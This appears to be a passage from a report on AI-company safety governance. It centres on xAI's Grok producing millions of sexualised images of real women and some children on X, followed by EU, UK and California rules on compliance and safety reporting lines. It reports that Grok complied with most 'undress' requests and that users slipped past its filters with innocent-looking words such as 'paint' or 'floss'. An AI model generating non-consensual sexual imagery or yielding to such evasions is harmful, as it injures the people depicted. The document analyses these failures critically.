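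xAI also had few safety staff of its own. Its AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, according to Siddiqui and colleagues, compared with dozens at OpenAI and other rivals. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, sets that figure against an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. The comparison is a little unfair, because the team's job was to prevent major harms such as cyberweapons, and other people handled product safety and the chatbot's behaviour. But three of the senior people responsible for safety and behaviour, including the head of product safety, Vincent Stark, announced in early December that they were leaving.

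Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led both research and safety, left about a week after the SpaceX deal, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). It is unclear who took over safety. One former employee told The Verge there was "zero safety whatsoever" at the company, according to The Decoder's *xAI’s founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. That can't be literally true, since xAI had a safety team. Devin Kim, an engineer, later claimed in a lawsuit that xAI had fired him in September 2025, before he could present safety problems to its leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026).

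After the image episode, xAI advertised for more safety staff. One job was to build models that detect abuse, spam and child-safety violations, which is trust-and-safety work inside a model developer. The company also sought a manager for law-enforcement response. The SpaceX link affected staffing most clearly in June 2026, when Jack Garabedian, an engineer from SpaceX's satellite-internet service, took charge of the human data team, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026). That team's hundreds of workers label Grok's replies and so influence what it learns to refuse.

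### What users could do, and when

According to the Canadian Commissioner's timeline, the Grok account on X could generate pictures from March 2025 and edit existing ones about a month later. In July, xAI introduced Grok Imagine, a model that better preserved people's faces when it altered photographs. A user could reply to a stranger's holiday picture, tell Grok to change her clothes, and see the result in the same public thread.

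People were misusing the tool well before December. One worker on the image generator told the Post that requests to "undress" someone were frequent from the spring of 2025, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. A June post calling attention to the problem got more than 27 million views. X's safety teams repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities.

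On 23 and 24 December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's. The button took users to Grok's website, where they could edit the picture and then post it on X. This made abuse easier, but it probably wasn't the main cause of the abuse that followed. The Grok account posted the millions of images that researchers later counted, and it had been able to edit pictures since spring.

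Demand for Grok's images changed more than the tool did. Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, found that the trend for sexualised pictures may have begun with adult-content creators who asked Grok for such pictures of themselves as advertising. Other users then made the same requests about women who had not agreed. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis, that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from that date, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

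The companies told the Commissioner that they began investigating on 28 December, after learning that Grok was producing non-consensual sexual images. Musk's bikini picture came three days later. The Commissioner also cites an apology that the Grok account posted for sexualising two young girls. But Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) pointed out on 2 January that a user had prompted the chatbot to write it, and found no official acknowledgement from either company or from Musk. The next day, Musk wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

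The restrictions came in steps:

- On 8 January, X limited image tools on the network to paying subscribers. Fortune (2026) noted that the company could in theory identify these users more easily, since it held their card details. The volume of images fell considerably, but critics said that X was now charging for abuse.
- By 14 January, the Grok account was responding differently to requests for images, according to researchers and to CNN's own observations in CP24's *Elon Musk’s Grok appears to modify image generation after outcry* (2026).
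- In mid-January, X said it had stopped the account, for all users worldwide, from editing pictures of real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis". It also said that users could no longer create such pictures where the law forbids them, and that xAI would do the same in the Grok app.

A week later, Conger and colleagues found that the account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The separate app and website continued to make sexual images in private. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, says xAI restricted the separate service early in the year. Both could be true if the block applied in Britain but not in the United States, where Post reporters found that users could still make such pictures in the app.

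### Counting the images

The three main estimates come from Conger and colleagues; the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that Musk sued in 2023; and Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* repeats the CCDH's figures.

| Source | Period | Method | Result |
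|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Total from an analytics company; two AI models sorted 525,000 images, and people checked a selection | At least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, 41% of the total |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | AI-assisted analysis of a random 20,000 images, scaled up to an estimated 4.6 million | About 3 million sexualised images, 65% of the total, including some 23,000 of children |
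| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | Google's Gemini model labelled 20,000 images; a person checked 100 | 53% showed people in minimal clothing; 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger |

The first two figures differ partly because the Times counted only images of women, while the CCDH also counted images of men and children. The CCDH's definition included swimwear. Neither figure is a count of pornographic images, and many of the images would break no rule if the person in them had consented.

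The CCDH's figure for children is the weakest, because it rests on 101 images. Even if the researchers judged every age correctly, chance alone puts the true number anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000. Bouchaud examined about 400 images in his sample of people who seemed to be 18 or younger and found that only 30 showed girls or young women in minimal clothing, less than a third of the CCDH's rate. The gap does not mean that either figure is wrong, because his sample mostly predates the surge and age is hard to judge from a picture.

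A researcher named Oh estimated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised, according to TechSpot's *Grok generating thousands of AI undressing deepfakes every hour*. The press also reported more than 6,000 sexualised images an hour. The Times figure works out at about 8,300 an hour, so the two hourly estimates are of the same order of magnitude. Copyleaks's much lower figure, about one non-consensual image a minute on 31 December, covers only the image stream it was watching.

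None of the large estimates measures consent. Bouchaud offers indirect evidence, since 97.5% of replies mentioning Grok came from someone other than the original poster. But that share includes ordinary questions as well as requests for pictures.

### Whose decision it was

News reports consistently hold Musk responsible, though mostly for the general direction. From May 2025 he was a constant presence at xAI, where he promoted "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spent talking to Grok. The company released a flirtatious companion called Ani and asked new hires whether they would work with explicit material. It had earlier told staff to skip sexual content so that Grok would not learn to make it. By summer, a worker on the image generator heard that labelling AI-made nudes was fine.

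One of Gold's sources said that at a staff meeting some weeks before the surge, Musk was "really unhappy" about restrictions on Grok Imagine. The three senior safety staff announced their departures around the same time, but the source did not say that the meeting was the reason. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, said he often showed her messages telling xAI's engineers to make Grok more "based". She was in a custody dispute with him, and Grok had generated sexualised images of her, so her account is not neutral.

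No report appears to name who approved the "Edit Image" button or describe a meeting where someone proposed holding it back. Musk may have approved the button himself, or he may have made his preferences clear enough that nobody thought it worth objecting.

Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". That may be true, since most of the disputed pictures showed people in bikinis or underwear. He added that Grok would refuse anything illegal, that "adversarial hacking" sometimes had unexpected results, and that the company fixed such bugs immediately. xAI replied to Gold only with an automatic email that read "Legacy Media Lies".

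Daily downloads of the Grok app were 72% higher during the episode, from 1 to 19 January, than in the same period in December, according to the market-research firm Sensor Tower. The increase helps explain why an executive watching usage might not hurry to end the abuse, though it does not show that anyone wanted the abuse.

### Where the generator failed

xAI's acceptable-use policy prohibited sexualising children and "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner". A picture of a real woman in a string bikini is humiliating but not obviously pornographic, so the policy did not clearly cover the commonest request. X's January announcement named revealing clothing, which was better. Grok's switch to leotards shows the limit of a rule that people apply garment by garment.

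The companies told the Commissioner that adversarial users had got round the safeguards with innocent-looking words such as "paint" or "floss". Some users did this, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the safeguards also let through undisguised requests. Bouchaud found that Grok complied with requests for a "tiny black bikini" and, for one picture that a teenager had posted of herself, with openly sexual instructions.

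Better filters existed. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told CNN that a developer can scan an image for children and make the model more cautious when it finds one, though this slows replies, takes more computing power and sometimes blocks harmless requests. One of Gold's sources doubted that xAI was still using outside tools to check for child abuse material. Thorn, which makes one such tool, said it no longer worked directly with X.

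It is unclear whether xAI had a launch review that could have stopped the feature. The Canadian Commissioner concluded that the companies launched the tool "without implementing appropriate safeguards at the outset", according to Global News' *Grok AI broke Canada’s laws, created 6K sexual deepfakes per hour*. Finding the fault did not require a sophisticated test, since users had been demonstrating it in public for months. xAI had been careless about launch documents before. The Verge reported that it took more than a month after releasing Grok 4 in July 2025 to publish the model card, the usual summary of safety tests.

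### Where the network failed

X's rules allow pornography, so its reviewers could not treat nudity alone as a violation. They had to judge consent, which is rarely clear from a picture. The Post reported that X relied mostly on hash-matching to find child abuse images, which misses newly edited ones.

xAI told the Commissioner that the Grok account is in many ways "like any other user account on X". On that description, X's staff could have deleted its posts in bulk or suspended it, as they might with an account that posts thousands of abusive pictures a day. X did remove some images and suspend some of the people who had asked for them. But the account that published the pictures stayed up, and the safety team apparently had no authority over it.

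Removal was also incomplete. Of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample, 29% were still accessible on 15 January, about a week after the first restriction, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the picture's direct address could still open it. X had removed 126 posts by 6 March after reports from users in Canada. That figure counts only successful reports, so it doesn't measure how many pictures Canadians appeared in. xAI said it had no reliable way to produce a similar figure for its separate app.

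In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh says that sexual images made without consent were a problem on X beyond Grok, and that the company blocked his organisation's research into the problem. Grok could also do harm without X. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that traces child abuse images, found that people had used the separate Grok app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. The scale came from combining Grok with X. One of the largest forums for fake sexual images hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, and even on the lower estimate, Grok passed that number in a few hours.

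Having the image generator refuse the requests would have prevented most of the harm with the least effort, so xAI's failure was the larger one. However, X had staff who had seen the danger and warned about it, which xAI's tiny team may not have had time to do. The obvious benefit of the merger would have been to bring those staff together with the people who controlled Grok's filters, but the merged company had not done this nine months later.

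### What regulators had concluded by December 2026

Canada's Privacy Commissioner published findings against X and xAI on 11 June. The companies argued that users are primarily responsible for what they generate and that people use the tools for "personal" and "artistic" purposes. The Commissioner replied that the companies needed valid consent from the people in the pictures because they had built the tool, hosted it and earned money from it. He recommended suspending the tool until safeguards were in place, according to Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*. The companies rejected his conclusions but promised further protections. He accepted that they had added several layers of safeguards, but not that they had shown the safeguards worked, and he left the case unresolved. He cannot issue orders or fines and would have to go to court, according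 to IAPP's *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law*.

**United Kingdom.** Ofcom opened an investigation of X in January. In its October update, Ofcom (2026) said that it had gathered its evidence and would now decide whether X had met its duties on illegal content. It had not yet issued a provisional view. The investigation covers how X assessed risk, how easily users can report illegal content and how X handled those reports. It does not cover images made in the separate Grok service, because of gaps in how British law treats chatbots. After negotiating with Ofcom, SpaceXAI, as the developer is now called, stopped British users from making or viewing pornographic images with Grok and stopped Ani from having sexually explicit conversations with them.

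Ofcom was also monitoring X's handling of hate and terror posts. X met its promised review times in the first quarter, but Ofcom remained worried about how effectively X removed illegal posts.

**European Union.** The European Commission opened its own investigation in late January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. It had not reached a decision by 3 December. Vergnolle found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three annual risk reports, and that in one it had rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that X should have included Grok because it is part of X's service or a related system. If the Commission agrees, a network could no longer leave a sister company's chatbot out of its risk reports, which would give its safety staff a reason to ask that company questions. The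 Commission fined X €120 million under the same law in December 2025, but for earlier conduct.

In response to the Grok episode, the EU separately banned tools that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect in early December. The Commission also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they protect users from such tools, according to Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect*.

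In early January, India ordered X to carry out a technical, procedural and "governance-level" review of Grok, which came closer than other regulators' actions to examining who was in charge. Malaysia, Australia, Brazil and California's attorney general opened investigations, and none appears to have announced a final decision. St. Clair sued in January, and four other people brought a proposed class action in San José. In July, xAI was trying to move that case to Texas, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*.

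## What the law requires of reporting lines

The regulators who pursued X and xAI over Grok focused mostly on what the companies had done about the images and asked little about who inside them could have objected. Article 41 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) already sets rules on this for the largest online services. Since 2025, a code of practice has offered something similar for the most capable AI models. Under both, a firm may still put its trust-and-safety team in any department, but it needs someone outside the business units who can take a problem to the firm's top leadership.

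### Article 41

The DSA's strictest duties apply to very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Article 41, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires each of these companies to have a compliance function of one or more officers. The function must be independent of the company's operations and have enough authority, stature and resources to do its work. *DSA Recital 99* bases this requirement on the complexity of the systems and the systemic risks they pose to society.

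The head of the function must be an independent senior manager. She reports directly to the management body and may warn it about risks or breaches of the law. The company cannot remove her without the management body's prior approval, so neither a vice-president nor the general counsel can dismiss her alone. The company must also give her name to its national regulator and the European Commission.

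The compliance officers organise the yearly independent audit, advise staff and monitor compliance. They must also ensure that the company identifies the risks listed in Article 34, such as illegal content and harm to minors, and takes effective measures against them. They can raise concerns, but they cannot give engineers orders, and nothing in Article 41 lets them block a launch.

The management body must also approve the company's risk policies at least once a year, take an active part in risk decisions and provide adequate resources.

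The trust-and-safety team is almost certainly not the compliance function, because staff who write rules and close accounts are running part of the service. A large platform therefore has both, and the compliance officers check the trust-and-safety staff as well as the product teams. If a trust-and-safety manager loses an argument about a new feature, Article 41 helps only if the head of compliance takes up the case. At Google, trust and safety probably reports to the head of global affairs, which Article 41 permits, but the head of compliance must be able to reach the management body without going through him.

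It also matters which directors the head of compliance can reach. Article 41 refers to the management body of the "provider", which for American firms is often a European subsidiary. Google's reports on its DSA audits, for example, come from Google Ireland Limited. If the management body means the subsidiary's directors, the head of compliance reports directly to a board in Dublin, while executives in California decide what to launch. The directors can pass on her warning, but the article doesn't require a reporting line to the parent company.

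### What the auditors found

The first audits produced 19 reports in 2024. Platforms did well on Article 41, and Deloitte lists the yearly approval of risk policies as one of the two duties with the best results.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the next round of audits, which covered 23 services. KPMG audits some platforms, so it has an interest in presenting the audits as useful. Depending on the paragraph of Article 41, between 88% and 96% of the services received a fully positive opinion, with the lowest share for the paragraph on management's time, involvement and resources. All the negative opinions went to one platform, which KPMG does not name.

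The auditors' comments were mostly about paperwork. Some companies could not produce good evidence of the compliance function's role, authority or reporting lines, and some lacked approvals from the head of compliance. Auditors often had to examine the work itself because they found no governance controls to rely on. In the first round, the paragraph on the head of compliance had drawn the most remarks, including complaints that a company had no formally established management body for the head of compliance to report to directly.

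In X's *TIUC DSA Audit Report* (2024), the consultancy FTI Consulting reported a high level of assurance that X's compliance function was independent of its operations and free of foreseeable conflicts of interest. The auditors based this partly on whether the expected roles and records existed.

The auditors were less satisfied with X's management body. The body knew about risk management, but X could not show that it took an active part in decisions, and X provided no evidence on resources. X had redacted the documents on approvals, so the auditors could not see who had been involved. They did not find X in breach, but they recommended that it keep full minutes of its risk-assessment meetings.

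Other first-round auditors seldom went even this far on the duties to assess and reduce risks. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reviewed all 19 reports and found that auditors mostly checked procedure, such as whether a platform had documented a process and linked each risk to a measure. Only X received negative opinions on these duties. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) calls the auditors' criteria "hollow" and praises FTI for recording what was missing. DSA Observatory notes that X then changed its auditor, while most platforms kept theirs.

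In the next round, X received no negative opinion on any individual duty, though its overall result was still negative because of the Commission's open investigations. Yet X had left Grok out of its yearly risk reports, so an independent compliance function was evidently not enough to get the chatbot assessed.

The overall results are an even weaker guide to how a company is run. An auditor must give a negative overall opinion if a company fails a single duty, and Google (2025) objects that the failure may concern only how the company documents its compliance. Google says it met 94% of its audited duties and still failed overall. Few people would accept the 2025 results as a ranking of safety, since Stripchat, a site for live sex shows, was the only service with a fully positive report and Wikipedia had the highest share of negative opinions.

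### Four roles in the code of practice

The EU's AI Act sets its own duties for providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. The experts who led the drafting of the code of practice's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission could begin enforcing them a year later.

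The Act contains little about organisation, though the European Commission's *Recital 114* mentions risk-management policies and accountability. The detail is in the code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025, which companies can choose to follow to show that they meet the binding duties. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code restricts innovation, but it must still comply with the Act (Euronews, 2025).

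The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), divides responsibility into four roles. A company can presume that it has defined its responsibilities properly if it follows the arrangement below, as appropriate for its risks.

| Role | What the holder does | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Watches how the company handles systemic risk | A committee of the board, or an independent council |
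| Ownership | Manages the risks and responds to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products |
| Support and monitoring | Helps and checks the owners, and conducts risk assessments | At least one executive who runs neither research nor products |
| Assurance | Tells the board whether the arrangements are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate |

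Article 41 keeps compliance officers entirely separate from operations. Under the code, the people who build the models remain responsible for the risks, and an executive with no stake in the launch checks their work. The code's approach seems right for models, because most of the remedies are changes to training. But how well the check works depends on who holds the monitoring role.

The companies in this report fit the arrangement unevenly. At OpenAI, Mark Chen would count as an owner, and Mia Glaese probably would too, since her title covers research as well as safety. It is unclear who does the monitoring. It may be the Safety Advisory Group, though the code assigns that role to an executive rather than a committee. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board fits the oversight role well.

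Anthropic has a similar difficulty if Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, is still the Responsible Scaling Officer. At Meta, Alexandr Wang owns the risks and makes the final decision on how they are assessed. Google's decision to move its responsibility team into global affairs fits the code better than leaving the team in DeepMind, because the head of global affairs builds no models.

The clearest mismatch was at xAI, where co-founder Jimmy Ba led both research and safety until February 2026. xAI could argue that it met its duties in another way, because the code's arrangement is only an example of how to comply. That flexibility is reasonable for companies of very different sizes, but it also means that readers can infer little about a company's reporting lines from its having signed the code.

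The code also requires management bodies to oversee whether the people in these roles have enough staff, money, information and computing power. A safety manager at a company that has signed can cite this written commitment when she asks for more, but her request still goes to the leaders who made the commitment.

The chapter's examples of a healthy risk culture include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks. These are indicators, so a company does not have to meet all of them.

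A company must describe its division of responsibility in the framework it sends to the Commission's AI Office. The public may see only a summary, and in some cases nothing. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has a section on risk responsibility. This should help companies that have never written a framework, though it also makes it easier for a company to submit a description of a structure it does not follow.

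### ChatGPT, and firms under both schemes

Google, Meta, Microsoft and the X–xAI group have very large online services and also build general-purpose models. OpenAI joined them on 31 August 2026, when the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* (Mondaq, 2026) reports that ChatGPT was the first AI assistant to be designated. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, and breaches can cost a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

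The Commission acted because ChatGPT can search the web. OpenAI had reported about 159 million monthly users of that function in the EU, more than three times the threshold. Many people use ChatGPT without searching, and it is unclear how far the duties extend to ordinary conversation. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that the chat function may count as a "related system" of the search engine, which would bring it into the risk assessment. Critics of X make the same argument about Grok. Vermeulen and Lemoine also point out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not its messaging service, so a single app can be partly covered.

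OpenAI will therefore need an independent head of compliance only months after it put its safety teams under the head of research. The teams can stay there, since Article 41 concerns a separate function. The new role could matter most for everyday harms. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no category for a chatbot that worsens a teenager's depression, but harms to minors and to mental well-being are among the risks that a DSA compliance officer must follow up. If the duties cover conversations, the head of compliance will have a legal right to take such a problem to the management body.

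The two European laws overlap when a company builds a model into a designated service. The DSA's rules on risk then apply, and the company can presume that it meets the corresponding duties in the AI Act, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 118*. The presumption ends if significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. On this reading, Google's Gemini in Search would fall under the DSA, while the same model sold to software developers would fall under the AI Act alone.

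One chain of command could mostly serve both schemes if the company carefully chooses who sits in the middle. The executives who run research and products would own the risks, and a single board committee would oversee them. Between the executives and the committee, one senior manager with no product to launch could head the DSA compliance function, do the code's support and monitoring, and manage both content specialists and model specialists.

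The head of compliance under the DSA must report directly to the management body, so a company cannot put her under a chief risk officer who does the monitoring. Under the code, the monitoring executive also conducts risk assessments, and a regulator might ask whether staff who test models every day are still independent of operations. The head of compliance should not provide the assurance either, because she would be vouching for her own work. A cautious company would probably appoint one person for each law, have both report to the same committee, and keep internal audit separate from them. If an Irish subsidiary holds the DSA role, at least one of the two will also need a line to the parent company's board.

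Such a committee would have been useful to the invented firm with the image generator and the social network, because two managers reporting to it might have considered the generator and the new posting button together. But the code covers dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation, so it does not apply to a sexual picture of one student. The DSA covers the network, and also the generator if it is built into the network. Neither set of rules on reporting lines covers a stand-alone generator with fewer than 45 million European users, although the EU's new ban on tools that make such pictures still applies.

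### Britain, California and the White House

Ofcom's codes on illegal content, in force since 17 March 2025 under the UK Online Safety Act, apply to far more companies than Article 41 does. Ofcom recommends that every provider name a person who is accountable to its most senior governance body for its illegal-content duties. Large services should also have that body review risk management once a year, and those with several kinds of risk should have an internal monitoring and assurance function. A company that follows the codes counts as meeting the corresponding duties, but it may take other measures if it can show that they also meet the duties. Ofcom can fine a company that breaks the duties up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Gaps in how British law treats chatbots limit the effect of these rules on AI developers.

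California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies most fully to developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, the internal governance practices that ensure the company follows it. They must keep to the framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law doesn't prescribe a particular reporting structure, so a company's framework could have the head of research approve everything.

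SB 53 requires large developers to give employees who work on catastrophic risk an anonymous way to report dangers without going through a manager. Developers must share these reports with officers and directors every quarter, but an officer whom a report accuses of wrongdoing is not entitled to see it through that process. Meta's plan to send Wang every report of a breach, including reports about him, seems to need an exception.

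The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. Microsoft did not sign. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI already has such a committee, so the accord adds little there. It could matter more at a company where one person controls the board, but such a company can also ignore a voluntary promise most easily.

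### Does the law turn safety into compliance work?

Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025) argues that the DSA helped turn trust and safety from an idealistic effort to protect human rights into "a dull compliance regime", with boxes for lawyers to check. Companies concentrated on meeting European rules and could relax in the United States, which has few. The article warns that the field could come to resemble human resources, which presents itself as helping people but mainly protects the company. It also blames Musk's cuts at X and political pressure from American conservatives.

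The audits support some of this. If auditors check whether a document exists, companies will hire people who are good at producing documents. KPMG reports that platforms have been hiring compliance officers and expanding the teams that check other teams' work. It doesn't say whether the money for this came from moderation or product safety, but at a firm with a fixed budget, some of it probably did.

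The counterargument is that trust-and-safety staff had little standing to lose. Before these laws, a moderator who objected to a feature could only appeal to a product manager's conscience or fear of bad publicity, but now she can say that the feature has to go into the risk assessment. KPMG also sees compliance becoming more important to boards and engineers. Workers at an industry conference told Platformer that new laws in the United States and elsewhere had belatedly forced their companies to pay attention to child safety, and that they were now building systems to check ages and detect grooming. Although this is compliance work, many of them had presumably wanted to build such systems for years.

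Meta's product reviews allow a rough comparison. When the company automated them, it left EU decisions with its Irish headquarters. European law thus seems to have preserved human review that Meta was willing to drop elsewhere. But this fits Platformer's argument as well as the reply to it, since Meta did not take the same care outside the EU.

How much standing a team gains probably depends on which paragraph regulators enforce. A head of compliance with a protected job helps the T&S team only if she takes its side. The management body's duty to provide adequate resources and take part in decisions would help the team directly, because the team usually loses on budgets and late objections. Platforms scored lowest on that paragraph, and X's auditors could not get the evidence they asked for on it. KPMG counted 58 requests for information that the Commission had sent platforms under the DSA.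 Most concerned risk assessment, recommendation systems, advertising and the protection of minors, and KPMG does not list the compliance function among the main subjects.

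## Closeness to developers or independence from them

The European rules let firms decide where to put the people who test models, write rules and build filters. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI moved these staff closer to its developers, while Google moved its own further away. Practitioners have disagreed for years about which is better, and both sides have a good argument.

### Findings that are cheap to fix and findings that are not

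The argument for closeness is that testers in the same group as the developers learn of their plans while those plans are still easy to change. If a tester finds that a model explains too readily how to track a former partner's phone, she can write better training examples and see the effect within days.

The argument for independence concerns problems that have no easy fix. If the same tester wants three more weeks, the manager who sets her goals may already have promised the launch date, and may sincerely believe that one week is enough. If she worked in another department, her manager would not have promised the date.

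The two sides disagree partly because they have different findings in mind. Closeness helps most with faults that developers will gladly fix once they know about them, while independence helps most when a fix would delay a launch or reduce revenue. Which matters more depends on how common each kind of fault is, and none of the six firms appears to publish how many findings delayed a release.

A rule-writing office that is distant from developers gains little from its independence if they consider it irrelevant, even when nobody is hiding anything. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), researchers observed about 22 hours of meetings at a technology organisation that wanted all its teams to adopt its responsible-AI (RAI) processes. They also interviewed two members of the governance team and three data scientists. They had come to improve the tools, but found that the bigger problem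 was that developers felt no connection to the processes and resisted them. One organisation and five interviews can't show how common this is.

Placing a team in the legal or policy department gives it distance from developers and more authority. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of people who do this work, found that the threat of regulation is one of the most effective ways to get money and staff for it, especially where a firm already has strong legal and compliance departments. But those departments exist to protect the firm. The review cites practitioners whose employers told them to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for harmful bias. It also draws on legal scholarship about American human-resources departments, which set up procedures after the anti-discrimination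 laws. Courts came to accept these procedures as evidence of good faith even where the underlying practices had not changed, a result that could reasonably satisfy a lawyer but not a safety tester.

A firm can try to combine closeness with independence. It can give a team outside research the right to use early versions of a model and attend planning meetings, or it can give a team inside research a route to the board. Access to models is easier to enforce, because testers notice when they can't log in. The route to the board works only if staff are willing to bypass their manager, and nobody can count how often they decide not to.

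Hub-and-spoke staff whom the central office pays are a compromise, though they may gradually come to share the hopes of the developers around them.

### One owner or several specialists

The firm must also decide whether to make one person responsible for the whole list of risks or to have specialists in each risk work separately alongside the engineers.

A single owner can spot risks that arise from a combination of changes. Suppose a new model is slightly better at imitating a writing style, finding personal details and holding a long conversation. Specialists in impersonation, privacy and emotional dependence may each judge the change in their area too small to matter, but someone who reads all three reports might recognise that together the changes make the model more useful for romance scams. Having a single owner also makes it less likely that two teams will each assume the other is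 handling a problem.

The argument for specialists is that dangers differ a great deal. For *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape*, researchers held workshops with trust-and-safety experts in five areas, from child safety to scams, and concluded that each area needs its own measures. Hash-matching, for example, works on known child abuse images but is much less useful against scammers, who keep changing their methods. Deng and colleagues likewise found more than 100 papers reporting that the available tools and guidelines were too general for the work. A generalist who owns the risk list may know too little about biology to notice that a reassuring result came from the wrong test.

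The two arrangements are compatible if specialists do the testing and one person is responsible for the overall assessment. OpenAI could work this way, since its subject leaders all report to the interim head of Safety Systems. But the person in that role needs time to read across subjects and the authority to demand another test, and would add little by only collecting and forwarding reports.

No team inside one firm can cover a risk that is spread over several firms. Deng and colleagues describe developers of general models who cannot see how people use the finished applications, and application developers who know little about how the model was made. Microsoft's central office is in the same position as those application developers whenever a product runs on another supplier's model.

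### The three lines model

Banks faced the conflict between taking risks and checking them long before AI developers did. Many use a scheme called the three lines of defence, which the Institute of Internal Auditors set out in 2013 and revised in 2020. The first line consists of the people who make the product and are responsible for its risks. The second line consists of specialists who help and challenge them. The third line consists of internal auditors, who examine the work of both groups and report to the board.

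Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, applied the scheme to AI developers. The owners would be the managers of individual products or, at a laboratory, the lead researcher on each project, with a chief technology officer or chief scientist ultimately responsible. He advised against splitting that final responsibility between executives because doing so can dilute it. The checkers would be the risk-management team and the legal and compliance team, and a chief risk officer would answer for the whole process.

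The auditors would look for flaws in the firm's policies, including ways for researchers to get round them. They could also hire a red team to look for anything the owners and checkers had missed. The auditors would report to a committee of the board, whose members work part-time and otherwise depend on what the executives tell them. In 2022 Schuett found no public sign that the large technology companies or the AI laboratories had adopted the scheme, though the large companies did have internal auditors.

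Schuett also wrote that lawyers can belong to either of the first two groups. They are owners if they are responsible for making sure that the firm complies, and checkers if they only advise. The table extends that reasoning to the usual work of a safety team, but its placements are illustrative and not Schuett's.

| Task | Role | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to refuse harmful requests | Owner | The team is making part of the product |
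| Closing abusive accounts | Owner | The team is running part of the service |
| Writing the usage policy | Owner or checker | It depends on whether the team decides or only drafts |
| Testing a model that other people trained | Checker | The team is judging someone else's work |
| Measuring how well its own filter works | Owner | The team is judging its own work |
| Deciding whether the firm's tests are good enough | Auditor | A safety team would be judging itself |

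A typical safety team does most of the first five, so it can't be classed simply as independent or not. The same engineer may build a filter and then report its failure rate. This is normal engineering, and the report may be completely honest, but an executive who reads it should not treat it as an outside opinion.

A large firm could divide the team, leaving the people who train models and build filters in research and moving those who test the finished model elsewhere. The builders learn a lot from the testers, though, and some of that would be lost. A small firm may not have enough people to divide.

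Schuett thought developers should generally avoid making their safety, ethics and policy teams the official checkers, because those teams rarely saw themselves as responsible for managing risk. That advice is now dated, because several developers employ people whose stated job is to assess a model's dangers before release.

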